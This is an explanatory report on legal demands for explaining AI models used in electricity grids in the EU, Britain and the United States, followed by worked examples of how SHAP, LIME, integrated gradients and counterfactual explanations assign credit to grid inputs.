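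The EU AI Act does more to limit vendors' secrecy than to make complex models understandable. Under the Digital Omnibus, a company that supplies a model or component for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The technical documentation must also let national authorities assess whether the system complies. Because of these requirements, a vendor can't refuse every question by citing trade secrets.

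The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to order companies to provide access to their AI systems and "explanations relating to" them. These explanations are a company's answers to an investigator, and could consist of test results or design documents. The AI Office mainly supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities would normally supervise a utility's own stability classifier.

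### Who has a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives an express right to an explanation, but excludes critical infrastructure. It covers decisions based on the high-risk systems in Annex III, "with the exception of systems listed under point 2 thereof", which include those used in electricity supply. A household that loses power because a high-risk model misjudged the grid, or the owner of a wind farm that had to shut down, therefore can't use the article to ask why. Anyone citing the AI Act as a reason to explain grid models has to rely on Articles 13 and 14, which serve the company using the system and the people who supervise it, and don't specify a method of explanation.

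Even where the right applies, it may not require much detail about the model. The person must be subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring falls under a different point of Annex III, so an energy supplier that used AI to assess a household's creditworthiness could face such a request. The supplier might answer that a model calculated a score, an employee reviewed it, and unpaid bills determined the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would probably require more than a general description of the procedure.

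Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, identifies the likely overlap as Articles 15 and 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a refused mobile-phone contract, the Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula was not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

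These rules could apply to the detection of electricity theft. If a distribution company's model flagged a household and its software automatically ordered a disconnection, the household could ask for the logic involved. If an inspector visited first and reached an independent conclusion, the decision would probably not count as fully automated. The GDPR is less likely to apply to security assessment, because line flows and substation voltages are not normally personal data.

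The owner of a power station can instead rely on Article 13 of the EU's electricity market regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/943, which requires redispatch to follow objective, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria. An owner who suspects unfair treatment would want to see those criteria and compare the station's treatment with that of its competitors. An explanation of the congestion tool's output on one evening might lead the owner to a useful question, but the owner would need to look at many evenings to find a pattern of discrimination.

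### Guidance in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. A 2023 government white paper instead gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own sectors, including "appropriate transparency and explainability". The white paper describes explainability as the extent to which the relevant people can access, interpret and understand a system's decision-making, and says the level should be proportionate to the risk.

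Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in May 2025. Ofgem wants companies to use AI in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, and the guidance sets out good practice for governance, risk assessment and staff competence. It does not add licence conditions or prescribe an explanation method, and using a neural network does not in itself breach it. Under a proportionate approach, a company that lets a model switch circuits has more to explain than one that uses a model to draft maintenance schedules.

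A licensee's binding duties come from its licence and from general law, including safety and data-protection law, and they apply whatever software it uses. If a network company breaches its licence after following a model's recommendation, Ofgem can fine it up to 10% of its turnover. The company might explain the model in its defence, but evidence that it had tested the model and trained its staff would probably help more, because Ofgem would be deciding whether the company had met its obligations. A company that had ignored the voluntary guidance might find it harder to argue that its precautions were adequate.

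### Rates, prudence and reliability in the United States

American utility law relies heavily on justification. The Federal Power Act requires rates for interstate transmission and wholesale power to be "just and reasonable", and state laws generally apply a similar standard to the rates that households pay. A utility that wants to raise a rate under section 205 of the Act has to prove that the increase meets the standard. If FERC or a customer challenges an existing rate under section 206, the challenger has the burden of proof. (FERC does not regulate ERCOT's rates, because the Texas grid is largely separate from its neighbours, so the state's own commission does so.)

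A model becomes relevant when a cost depends on it. For example, a utility that uses a machine-learning forecast to justify a new substation has to persuade the commission that the forecast is a reasonable basis for spending the money. It can present the forecast's past errors, its assumptions and a comparison with other methods, and opponents can ask for the data behind them. A SHAP chart might show that new data centres account for most of the predicted growth. That would identify the assumption to examine, but not establish whether anyone will build the data centres. If the dispute reaches a federal court, the judges check, among other things, whether substantial evidence supports FERC's findings, rather than repeating the forecast.

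The Federal Power Act also prohibits undue discrimination and requires utilities to file the practices that significantly affect their rates. This could be a serious obstacle to using a learned model to set prices, because traders and generators have to know the rules in advance. A model retrained every month might in effect change those rules without a new filing, and explaining its prices afterwards would not solve that problem.

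In a prudence review, a commission decides whether customers should pay for something a utility has done. The usual test is whether a reasonable utility manager could have made the same decision in the same circumstances, with the information available at the time, so a bad result does not by itself make the decision imprudent. FERC presumes that a utility acted prudently until a challenger raises serious doubt, and the utility then has to prove that it did.

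For a learned model, much would depend on whether managers had tested it on rare faults, whether they knew that it became unreliable when the grid's layout changed, and what they told staff to do when it disagreed with the conventional calculation. An explanation that an operator saw at the time of the decision is also evidence, because it was part of the information available. An explanation that an expert computes two years later may help show what went wrong with the model, but it can't show what the operator knew. A utility that displays explanations in its control room therefore has good reason to save them as they appeared.

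NERC's reliability standards, which FERC makes mandatory, mostly concern what companies do. Under standard TOP-001, a transmission operator must act to keep its part of the grid reliable and ensure that someone carries out the half-hourly assessment of the grid. NERC's definition of this assessment lists what it must take into account, such as demand, generation, outages and equipment limits. The definition doesn't prescribe a type of calculation and allows a third party to provide the assessment, so it does not explicitly exclude a learned classifier.

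Other standards would still make it difficult to rely on a classifier without safeguards. TOP-010 requires procedures for addressing the quality of data and analysis, so a company would need some way to recognise poor results. PER-003 requires certified people in the control room. If a model's advice leads to a violation, the company is responsible, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. These standards do not require the company to explain individual outputs. NERC's 2024 white paper recommends that operators be able to question an AI tool, but its advice is not binding.

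Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires companies that let certain AI systems control critical infrastructure to adopt a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of frameworks such as NIST's. By contrast, Regulation B, a federal credit rule, entitles customers who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. This rule can apply to utilities that supply electricity before the customer pays for it. A feature attribution might help a utility prepare a notice of these reasons, provided it identified the factors that actually led to the refusal.

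The table compares these demands, on the generous assumption that the post-hoc explanation describes the model correctly.

| Audience | Legal basis | What the company must show or provide | Would a post-hoc explanation meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room staff and engineers, EU | AI Act, Article 13 and Article 14, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Outputs that staff can interpret, known limits, and the means to overrule or stop the system | In part; staff also need accuracy figures and working controls |
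| AI authorities, EU | AI Act, Article 11, Article 12 and Article 26, from December 2027 | Technical documentation, logs and competent supervision | No |
| People affected by electricity-supply systems, EU | AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing, because the article excludes these systems | There is no demand to meet |
| People subject to fully automated decisions, EU | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles behind the decision, in understandable terms | Possibly, if it is in plain language and covers the whole decision |
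| Owners of power stations, EU | Regulation (EU) 2019/943, Article 13 | Objective, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria for redispatch | No; it could only support other evidence |
| Ofgem, Great Britain | Licence conditions, with voluntary AI guidance | Compliance with the licence; under the guidance, AI governance in proportion to the risk | It could support the company's case |
| FERC and state commissions | Just and reasonable rates | Evidence that a proposed increase is justified | No; it could point to assumptions that need checking |
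| FERC and state commissions | Prudence review | A reasonable decision on the information available at the time | No; one that staff saw at the time is part of the evidence |
| Federal courts reviewing FERC | Federal Power Act | Substantial evidence for FERC's findings, which FERC must show | No; it could be one piece of evidence |
| NERC and FERC, on reliability | TOP-001, TOP-010 and PER-003 | Timely assessments, checks on their quality and certified staff | No |
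| Applicants for credit, United States | Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for a refusal | Possibly, if it identifies the real reasons |

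## How feature attribution works

A supplier that uses a feature attribution in a notice of refusal has to know what the attribution measures, and so does an engineer who uses one to find out why a model classified the grid as secure. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients calculate each input's share of an output in different ways, and all three require the user to make choices that can change which input ranks highest.

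For example, a classifier might give a probability of 0.80 that the grid is insecure this evening, compared with an average of 0.10. Three inputs are unusual: load is high (L), wind is low (W) and a transmission line is out of service (T). A feature attribution divides the 0.70 difference among these inputs.

### Averaging over every order

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a result about how players who earn something together should share it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies this result by treating a model's inputs as the players and its output as the earnings.

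The user first runs the model with some inputs at tonight's values and the rest at ordinary values. v(LW) is the average output with tonight's load and wind but the line in its ordinary state. The results might be v(L) = 0.30, v(W) = 0.15, v(T) = 0.20, v(LW) = 0.45, v(LT) = 0.60 and v(WT) = 0.25, with an output of 0.10 when no input is at tonight's value and 0.80 when all three are.

Load's share is still unclear because its effect depends on the other inputs. High load alone raises the output by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30, but when the wind is already low and the line is already out, it raises the output by 0.55, from 0.25 to 0.80. Shapley's solution is to add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one changes the output.

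| Order | L adds | W adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, W, T | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| L, T, W | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| W, L, T | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| W, T, L | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| T, L, W | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| T, W, L | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.117 | 0.217 |

The averages add up to 0.70, apart from rounding. As a formula, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

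where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For load this gives 0.20/3 + 0.30/6 + 0.40/6 + 0.55/3 = 0.367.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula that meets four requirements, or axioms. Efficiency means that the contributions add up to the whole difference. Symmetry means that two inputs get the same contribution if they always add the same amount. Under the dummy axiom, an input that never adds anything gets zero. Linearity means that the contributions to a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the contributions to each. For example, ERCOT's load forecast is the average of seven models, so an engineer could explain each model and average the results. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list, which includes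 consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution must not fall.

These requirements are reasonable, but they leave out things a control-room operator may care about, such as the order of events. Suppose the load and wind had been known since morning and the line tripped at 17:50. The operator might say that the outage raised the risk from 0.45 to 0.80, so its share is 0.35. SHAP assigns the outage 0.217 because it averages the outage's contribution over all six possible orders, including those in which the line fails first.

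Every added input doubles the number of combinations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs. For models made of decision trees, a method called TreeSHAP avoids the problem by using the trees' structure to calculate exact values quickly. For other models, users usually have to estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

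### Fitting a line around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP. The method is based on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave almost like a straight line close to a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case by switching some of its inputs off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model g to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

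LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the black-box model's output for the altered copy z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original case grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complicated explanations, usually by limiting the number of inputs that g may use.

The example has only eight combinations, so LIME can use them all. Suppose σ is set so that the weight halves for each input returned to its ordinary value. The fitted line then gives contributions of 0.42 for load, 0.14 for wind and 0.26 for the outage. These add up to 0.82, but the difference to explain is 0.70. The line also predicts 0.75 for tonight, while the model's output is 0.80. If all eight combinations have equal weight, the contributions are 0.36, 0.11 and 0.21, and the line predicts 0.70 for tonight. The user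 has to choose σ, and nothing in the model indicates the right value.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may curve so sharply, even near one case, that no line describes it well. They suggest measuring how well the line fits and showing the result to the user. An operator would then at least know that the line was off by 0.05 or 0.10.

Lundberg and Lee found weights that make this kind of regression produce Shapley values. A combination with k of the n inputs switched on gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. The weight is infinite for zero inputs and for all n inputs, which forces the regression to give exactly 0.10 and 0.80 in those two cases. With three inputs, the other six combinations all get the same weight, and the result is again 0.367, 0.117 and 0.217. This method, Kernel SHAP, works on any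 model that the user can run. Like LIME, it normally relies on a random sample of combinations, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

A solar power study shows how easily people can read too much into the coefficients. In *Demystifying Cyberattacks*, Paul, Vijayshankar and Macwan (2024) took data from a simulated power network with solar inverters, multiplied some readings by five and deleted others, and trained a classifier to detect the changes. They then applied LIME to individual cases. In one case that the classifier had flagged, the forecast output of one inverter counted strongly towards an attack, while three other inputs counted towards normal operation. Paul and colleagues infer that the attack had not altered those three inputs. But LIME's coefficients describe what influenced the classifier, which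 could have missed a manipulated reading.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients works only on models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs, such as neural networks. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient at the case being explained is not enough to explain the output, because it can miss an input that matters. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit, even though the output depends on it alone. A classifier whose predicted probability of danger is already close to 1 can behave in the same way, since a little more load hardly changes its output.

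They therefore add up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as an ordinary hour, to the actual case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual case. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The contributions sum to F(x) − F(x′) because the small changes along the path add up to the total change.

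To apply this to the example, let each input run from 0 (ordinary) to 1 (tonight), and suppose the network computes

F = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.05W + 0.10T + 0.10LW + 0.20LT + 0.05LWT

This reproduces all eight outputs. On the straight path, L, W and T all equal α, so the gradient with respect to load is 0.20 + 0.30α + 0.05α². Its integral from 0 to 1 is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.017 = 0.367, the same as the Shapley value. The integrals for wind and the outage also equal their Shapley values.

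If the output depends on the square of load, so that L² replaces L in the formula, the eight outputs stay the same because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, and so do the Shapley values. But integrated gradients now gives load 0.425, wind 0.096 and the outage 0.179, because it uses the model's behaviour between the baseline and the actual case, which SHAP does not. This can be a strength for load, which does pass through the values in between. It is odd for the outage, because halfway along the path the network's input describes a line that is 50% out of service.

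Integrated gradients and the Shapley formula can divide credit differently, as an example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. The model's output is the smaller of two inputs, which start at zero and end at 1 and 3. On a grid, the output could be the capacity of a line and a transformer connected in series. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, the bottleneck, while the Shapley formula gives each input half. The researchers consider the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

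Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy its axioms. They offer new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. A variant called GradientSHAP averages the calculation over many baselines drawn from the data. *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP* (2026) applies it to wind-power forecasts and reports that the explanations largely agree with how wind power behaves.

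### What the axioms leave to the user

Shapley's proof settles how to divide the total for a given list of values v, but the user still has to set those values by deciding what the model's output should be when an input is "absent". *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several ways of doing this and finds such different results that it calls the uniqueness proof meaningless for explaining models. That is a little harsh, since the proof still rules out other ways of dividing the total once the user has fixed v. But a company can't defend a SHAP chart as the only fair one merely by citing Shapley.

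The baseline is the easiest of these choices to illustrate. Suppose an engineer knows that the load is high and wants to know why tonight is worse than other evenings with the same load. The comparison now starts at 0.30 instead of 0.10. If wind and outages on those other evenings are at their usual levels, low wind adds 0.15 or 0.20 and the outage adds 0.30 or 0.35, depending on which is added first. Averaging over the two orders gives shares of 0.175 for wind and 0.325 for the outage. Load gets no share because it is the same tonight as on the other evenings.

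Attributions also depend on the type of output being explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, find that the most important input, and even the sign of a contribution, can differ between a model's probability and the yes-or-no decision based on it. Suppose the control room sees only an alarm that goes off above 0.50, and that each of the eight figures is a single output. Only the combinations LT and LWT set off the alarm, so load and the outage each get half the credit and wind gets none.

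| What the attribution explains | L | W | T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight's probability against ordinary hours | 0.367 | 0.117 | 0.217 | 0.70 |
| Against hours with the same high load | 0 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Against hours with the same line out | 0.475 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.60 |
| The alarm (1) against no alarm (0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Every row comes from the same model, evening and formula. A company could choose the row that suited it, and a trader in a dispute with the company could choose another. Sarpong and Commey therefore want anyone who publishes an attribution to report the assumptions behind it. A utility that saves explanations for later review would have to save the baseline with them.

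Software often sets a default baseline, which can be a poor choice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that an all-zeros baseline is common but can give misleading results, because the meaning of zero may be arbitrary. In a load forecast, the zeros could mean no demand, a temperature of 0 °C and midnight. The software would then explain a forecast for 18:00 on a mild day by comparing it with an hour that has never occurred.

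### When load, temperature and hour move together

Load, temperature and hour of day tend to change together. On a winter evening, for example, it is dark and cold, people come home, and demand rises. A user who wants to know what one of these inputs contributes to a model's prediction therefore has to decide what to do with the others.

One approach, interventional SHAP, fixes some inputs at tonight's values and draws the rest from the data, ignoring how they relate to the fixed ones. This can create impossible hours, such as six o'clock on a January evening with the temperature of a July afternoon. The model still produces an output for such an hour, but its training data contained nothing similar. Conditional SHAP draws the other inputs only from hours that resemble tonight. If load is fixed at a high value, for example, it draws temperatures mostly from cold hours.

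Suppose that in the records for the example's grid, high load and low wind always occur together. Knowing that load is high then also means knowing that wind is low, so the conditional v(L) rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the value of v(LW). v(W) also rises to 0.45, and v(LT) and v(WT) both become 0.80. The other values stay the same if outages are unrelated to the weather. The Shapley formula now gives load 0.217, wind 0.217 and the outage 0.267. The outage moves from second place to first, although neither the model nor the evening has changed. If load and wind were less closely connected, the attributions would fall between these and the original ones.

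Conditional SHAP can also credit an input that the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a model that copies the first of two yes-or-no inputs. Suppose the first is high load and the second is cold weather, each is true half the time, and they agree in 90% of hours. On a cold evening with high load, the output is 1 against an average of 0.50. Interventional SHAP gives the whole 0.50 to load. Conditional SHAP gives 0.30 to load and 0.20 to cold weather, because knowing that it is cold helps to predict the output. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies to v, and v changes here when the weather becomes known. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a simple medical model, where conditional values credited seven inputs that the model ignored.

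They also describe a problem with precise measurements. If no earlier record has exactly tonight's load, temperature or wind speed, the only match in the data is tonight itself. Each input then appears to determine the output completely, so all of them get equal credit. The user has to decide how similar an hour must be to count as a match, which is another setting that affects the result.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither approach is right in general. Interventional values are true to the model, because they credit only inputs that it uses, and conditional values are true to the data. An engineer looking for a fault in a classifier would probably want interventional values, with some caution about the impossible hours. *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI* (2025) chooses conditional values because its aim is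 to explain the models rather than the data, which is the opposite of the usual advice. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages and then offer a shortcut that assumes the inputs are independent. A reader therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP" on a chart which kind of values it shows.

Grouping the inputs avoids some of this problem. If the user treats load and wind as one input, both approaches give the pair 0.475 and the outage 0.225, because v(LW) and v(T) are the same in each. The chart then no longer separates load from wind, but the data contain little evidence for separating them when the two always occur together.

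### What researchers found with SHAP

In *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI*, Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut (2021) used SHAP to study why grid frequency deviates from 50 hertz. They trained models made of decision trees on public data from 2015 to 2019, with 66 inputs such as prices, forecast errors and the hourly change in output from each type of power station. The models predicted four hourly measures, including the largest deviation and how fast the frequency changed at the start of the hour. For the largest deviation, the change in load was by far the most important input in continental Europe, while forecast errors were the most important in the Nordic countries. In Great Britain, many inputs mattered about equally, with wind power among the strongest.

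One result depended on how SHAP treats correlated inputs. In continental Europe, rising nuclear output tends to accompany upward jumps in frequency, but interventional SHAP gave the opposite relationship. Kruse and colleagues explain that nuclear plants change their output slowly and so offset the jump that faster plants cause. When they compared the SHAP results with how fast each type of plant changes its output, most were consistent. The results for British gas plants were not, probably because these plants supply much of the reserve power and so change their output in response to the frequency.

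The same three researchers found a clearer case of this in *Secondary control activation analysed and predicted with explainable AI* (2021), a study of the reserve power that Germany activates within minutes to restore the frequency. Their most accurate model relied heavily on the output of hydropower plants. These plants provide much of the reserve, so the need for reserve probably made them run. When the researchers removed the actual output of such plants from the inputs, accuracy fell, but forecast errors, a plausible cause of the need for reserve, moved up the ranking. An operator who wanted to know why Germany needed so much reserve would have learned more from the less accurate model.

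Pütz, Kruse and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Changes in Power Systems Explored with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether SHAP could detect the effects of new market rules. Germany and Austria shared one electricity price until October 2018, when regulators split the zone. The researchers trained separate models of the Austrian price for the year before and the year after. In the tree-based models, Germany's residual load (demand minus wind, solar and run-of-river hydropower) was more than five times as important as Austria's before the split and two to three times as important after it. One would expect this drop when Austrian buyers lose unlimited access to German power.

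Pütz and colleagues' other case was harder to interpret. Germany changed how it selected suppliers of reserve power in 2018 and changed it back in July 2019. After the second change, lignite generation became less important in the models and gas became more important. But the producer price of gas also fell by almost 22% between the two periods, while the price of lignite rose by about 3%, so they don't attribute the shift to the rules with any certainty. Using SHAP to compare models trained on different periods doesn't control for other changes between those periods.

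A later market reform came closer to testing the 2021 study's finding that sudden changes in load and generation are important. On 1 October 2025, Europe's day-ahead market moved from hourly to quarter-hourly trading, which breaks the hourly jumps in generation into smaller steps. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations in the European Power Grid* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the grid's frequency in the last three months of 2025 with the same months of 2024, without using SHAP. The time spent at least 0.075 hertz too high fell from 2.23 hours to 0.61, and the time spent at least 0.075 hertz too low fell from 3.49 hours to 1.70. This supports the 2021 finding, but it is a limited success for SHAP because engineers had already identified hourly trading as a cause of the deviations in 2009.

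Researchers have since applied SHAP more widely. Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis in Optimal Power Flow*, list its use in assessing stability, controlling solar plants and diagnosing risks to transmission lines. *High-fidelity inference of power grid frequency distributions* (2026) cites a 2025 follow-up to the frequency study, co-written by Schäfer, on scheduled and random influences.

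*Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) explains day-ahead load forecasts for TransnetBW, a German system operator. The models had already learned from large collections of other time series and can make a forecast with some inputs missing, so the researchers withhold an input instead of inventing a value for it. They also sort the inputs into seven groups (four periods of past load, plus temperature, sunlight and holidays), so an exact calculation needs only 128 forecasts. The explanations agreed with what experts know about the effects of weather and the calendar. But a model that doesn't receive the temperature may partly infer it from yesterday's load, so this method can still divide credit between related inputs.

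*Analysing drivers and interdependencies in European electricity markets using XAI* (Pesenti and O'Sullivan, 2026) examines prices in 39 European zones, with up to 122 inputs per zone. Pesenti and O'Sullivan group related inputs because their contributions often cancel out. If two inputs from the same neighbouring country contribute +€10 and −€9 to an hourly price, adding their sizes gives that country a total of €19, although its net effect is €1. Pesenti and O'Sullivan therefore sum the contributions within each group before measuring their size. They find that solar power, with only 10% of generation, matters more than any other source in setting prices. This finding describes how the models' outputs vary with solar generation, and a regulator would need other evidence to predict how building more solar plants would affect prices.

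### Remedies and mistakes

An attribution shows how much of the difference between this output and a chosen baseline the method assigns to each input. A control-room operator more often wants to know what would lower the risk. In the original example, load has a share of 0.367, but returning it to an ordinary level would lower the model's output by 0.55, from 0.80 to 0.25. Putting the line back into service would lower it by 0.35, although the outage's share is only 0.217. The shares are smaller than these effects because the three dangers reinforce one another and SHAP divides the joint effect among them. The list also doesn't show which inputs anyone can change. Nobody can raise the wind, and cutting off customers is a last resort, so restoring the line may be the first step to take even though the outage is second on the list. A counterfactual explanation addresses such changes directly,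 but like an attribution, it describes the model rather than the grid.

An attribution also cannot establish that the output is correct. If a simulation showed that the grid would survive every contingency tonight, the 0.80 would be a false alarm, but the contributions would still be 0.367, 0.117 and 0.217 and add up to 0.70. Lundberg and Lee use "local accuracy" to mean agreement with the model's output, whatever the state of the grid.

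Attributions can sometimes expose a mistake, however. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and was right in 94% of test cases. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject but happened to be common in one set of messages. An engineer might find a similar mistake in a stability classifier if an attribution showed that its output depended mainly on a sensor that had been offline for a week. But an attribution to high load, low wind and a line outage would not make the engineer suspicious, even on the evening of the false alarm, because those are plausible causes of instability.

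## How counterfactuals, surrogate models and written explanations work

A counterfactual explanation shows how far load would have to fall to clear a warning, which feature attributions don't show. A surrogate model approximates the rules that a black-box model follows across many cases. A language model can turn results like these into ordinary sentences.

### The smallest change that flips the output

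A counterfactual explanation is the solution to an optimisation problem. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write it roughly as

minimise d(x, x′), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ being feasible

where h is the model, x is the actual case, x′ is an altered case and d is the distance between them. Physical limits go into the definition of "feasible". For example, a generator can't exceed its capacity, and a line is either in service or out.

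Suppose again that a classifier puts tonight's risk at 0.80, with load high, wind low and a transmission line out. An alarm goes off above 0.50. Putting the line back into service lowers the output to 0.45, which clears the alarm. If the output rises linearly with load, removing about 55% of the excess load also clears it. The distance measure d determines which change is smaller, so somebody has to decide how many megawatts of load to treat as equivalent to one line.

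The smallest change also leaves little margin. With the line restored, the output is only 0.05 below the threshold, so a little more load would set off the alarm again. To lower the output to a safer 0.30, an operator would have to restore the line and remove half the excess load.

Vidal and Ferry want a counterfactual to alter few inputs, and only ones that people can change. The altered case should resemble real ones, and the change should still work after a small disturbance or an update to the model. They warn that the common search methods, which follow the model's gradient, can find a change much larger than necessary, or miss one that exists. Exact optimisation methods can prove that no smaller change would work, but they become slow on large models. In some work on graph neural networks, the change is the removal of a line rather than a change to a number.

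### Why the cheap power station stayed off

*Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) applies the idea to the classical optimisation programs that choose which power stations run. Although these programs are not learned models, it can be hard to see why they chose one plan over another. In Great Britain, people have long argued about "skips", in which the system operator takes a balancing offer that looks more expensive than one it passed over. The operator publishes a dataset of its actions, the reasons for them and the alternatives it dismissed. A regulator or the owner of a skipped power station might also want to know what would have had to be different for the skipped offer to be accepted.

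For example, suppose a city needs 300 MW for one hour. A plant in the city can supply all of it at €60 per megawatt-hour. A plant in the north charges €20, but it can't run below 200 MW, it has no customers nearby, and the line to the city carries at most 150 MW, so the plant stays off. Another 50 MW of line capacity would let it run. But if starting it costs €10,000, the cheapest plan would still leave it off, because at 200 MW it would save only 200 × (60 − 20) = €8,000. The saving exceeds the starting cost only above 250 MW, so the counterfactual is slightly more than 100 MW of extra line capacity. The owner also learns that with the present line, no bid would have been low enough.

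Because the desired plan has to be the cheapest one, and not merely a possible one, the program must solve one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise ‖Ω − Ω₀‖₁, subject to x being the cheapest plan for Ω, x meeting the request, and Ω differing from Ω₀ only where the user allows it

Here Ω₀ is the actual set of inputs, Ω is the altered set, and the bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute changes. Using this sum tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, which makes the answer easier to read. Fritz and Bukhsh allow only demand to change. A user can ask why a power station did not produce at least a certain amount, or why it was off at a certain hour.

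For the first question, Fritz and Bukhsh use the simplified, linear power-flow equations, which let them replace the inner problem with a list of conditions that any cheapest plan must meet. Each limit in the grid can have either spare room or a price (what one more megawatt of room would save), but not both. A large grid has hundreds or thousands of these either-or conditions, and the number of combinations makes the problem slow to solve. To speed it up, they also tried solving 5,000 cases with different demand, finding the limits that always or never applied, and fixing those in advance.

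Questions about whether a station is on or off need another approach, because on-off decisions don't satisfy such simple conditions. One program calculates the smallest change in demand that makes the requested schedule better than every alternative found so far. A second program then solves the ordinary scheduling problem for that demand. If it finds a better schedule that leaves the station off, the first program adds that schedule to the alternatives and runs again.

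In the dispatch example, which uses a five-node grid, the cheapest station produced 234 MW of a possible 500, and the user asked why it did not produce at least 400. The smallest change that would have been enough was 50 MW more demand at one node. This relieved a congested line and let the station produce 166 MW more. A different line had the highest price on its limit, so an engineer who went by those prices would have started with the wrong line.

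In one scheduling example with three power stations, a station that costs $50 per megawatt-hour ran in the morning instead of one that costs $20. The cheaper station can raise its output by only 40 MW an hour, and demand rose too steeply for it between 6:00 and 8:00. If demand at 7:00 had been about 18 MW lower, the cheaper station would have run instead, and the schedule would have changed between 5:00 and 14:00.

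Fritz and Bukhsh then generated 200 questions for each of several standard test grids and gave a laptop-class computer ten minutes for each question.

| Type of question and size of grid | Answered by the exact method | Answered with the shortcut | Average time with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 89 nodes | 200 | 200 | 0.3 seconds |
| Output, 118 nodes | 153 | 200 | 6.0 seconds |
| Output, 300 nodes | 0 | 200 | 6.6 seconds |
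| On or off, 118 nodes | 190 | 193 | 29.6 seconds |
| On or off, 300 nodes | 162 | 183 | 24.8 seconds |

The shortcut doesn't guarantee the smallest change. On most grids its answers were close to the exact ones, but on a 30-node grid the average change was 21.1% of peak demand, compared with 5.8% for the exact method. Fritz and Bukhsh suspect they set some numerical bounds too tightly. An owner who received the larger figure would think the station had been much further from running than it was.

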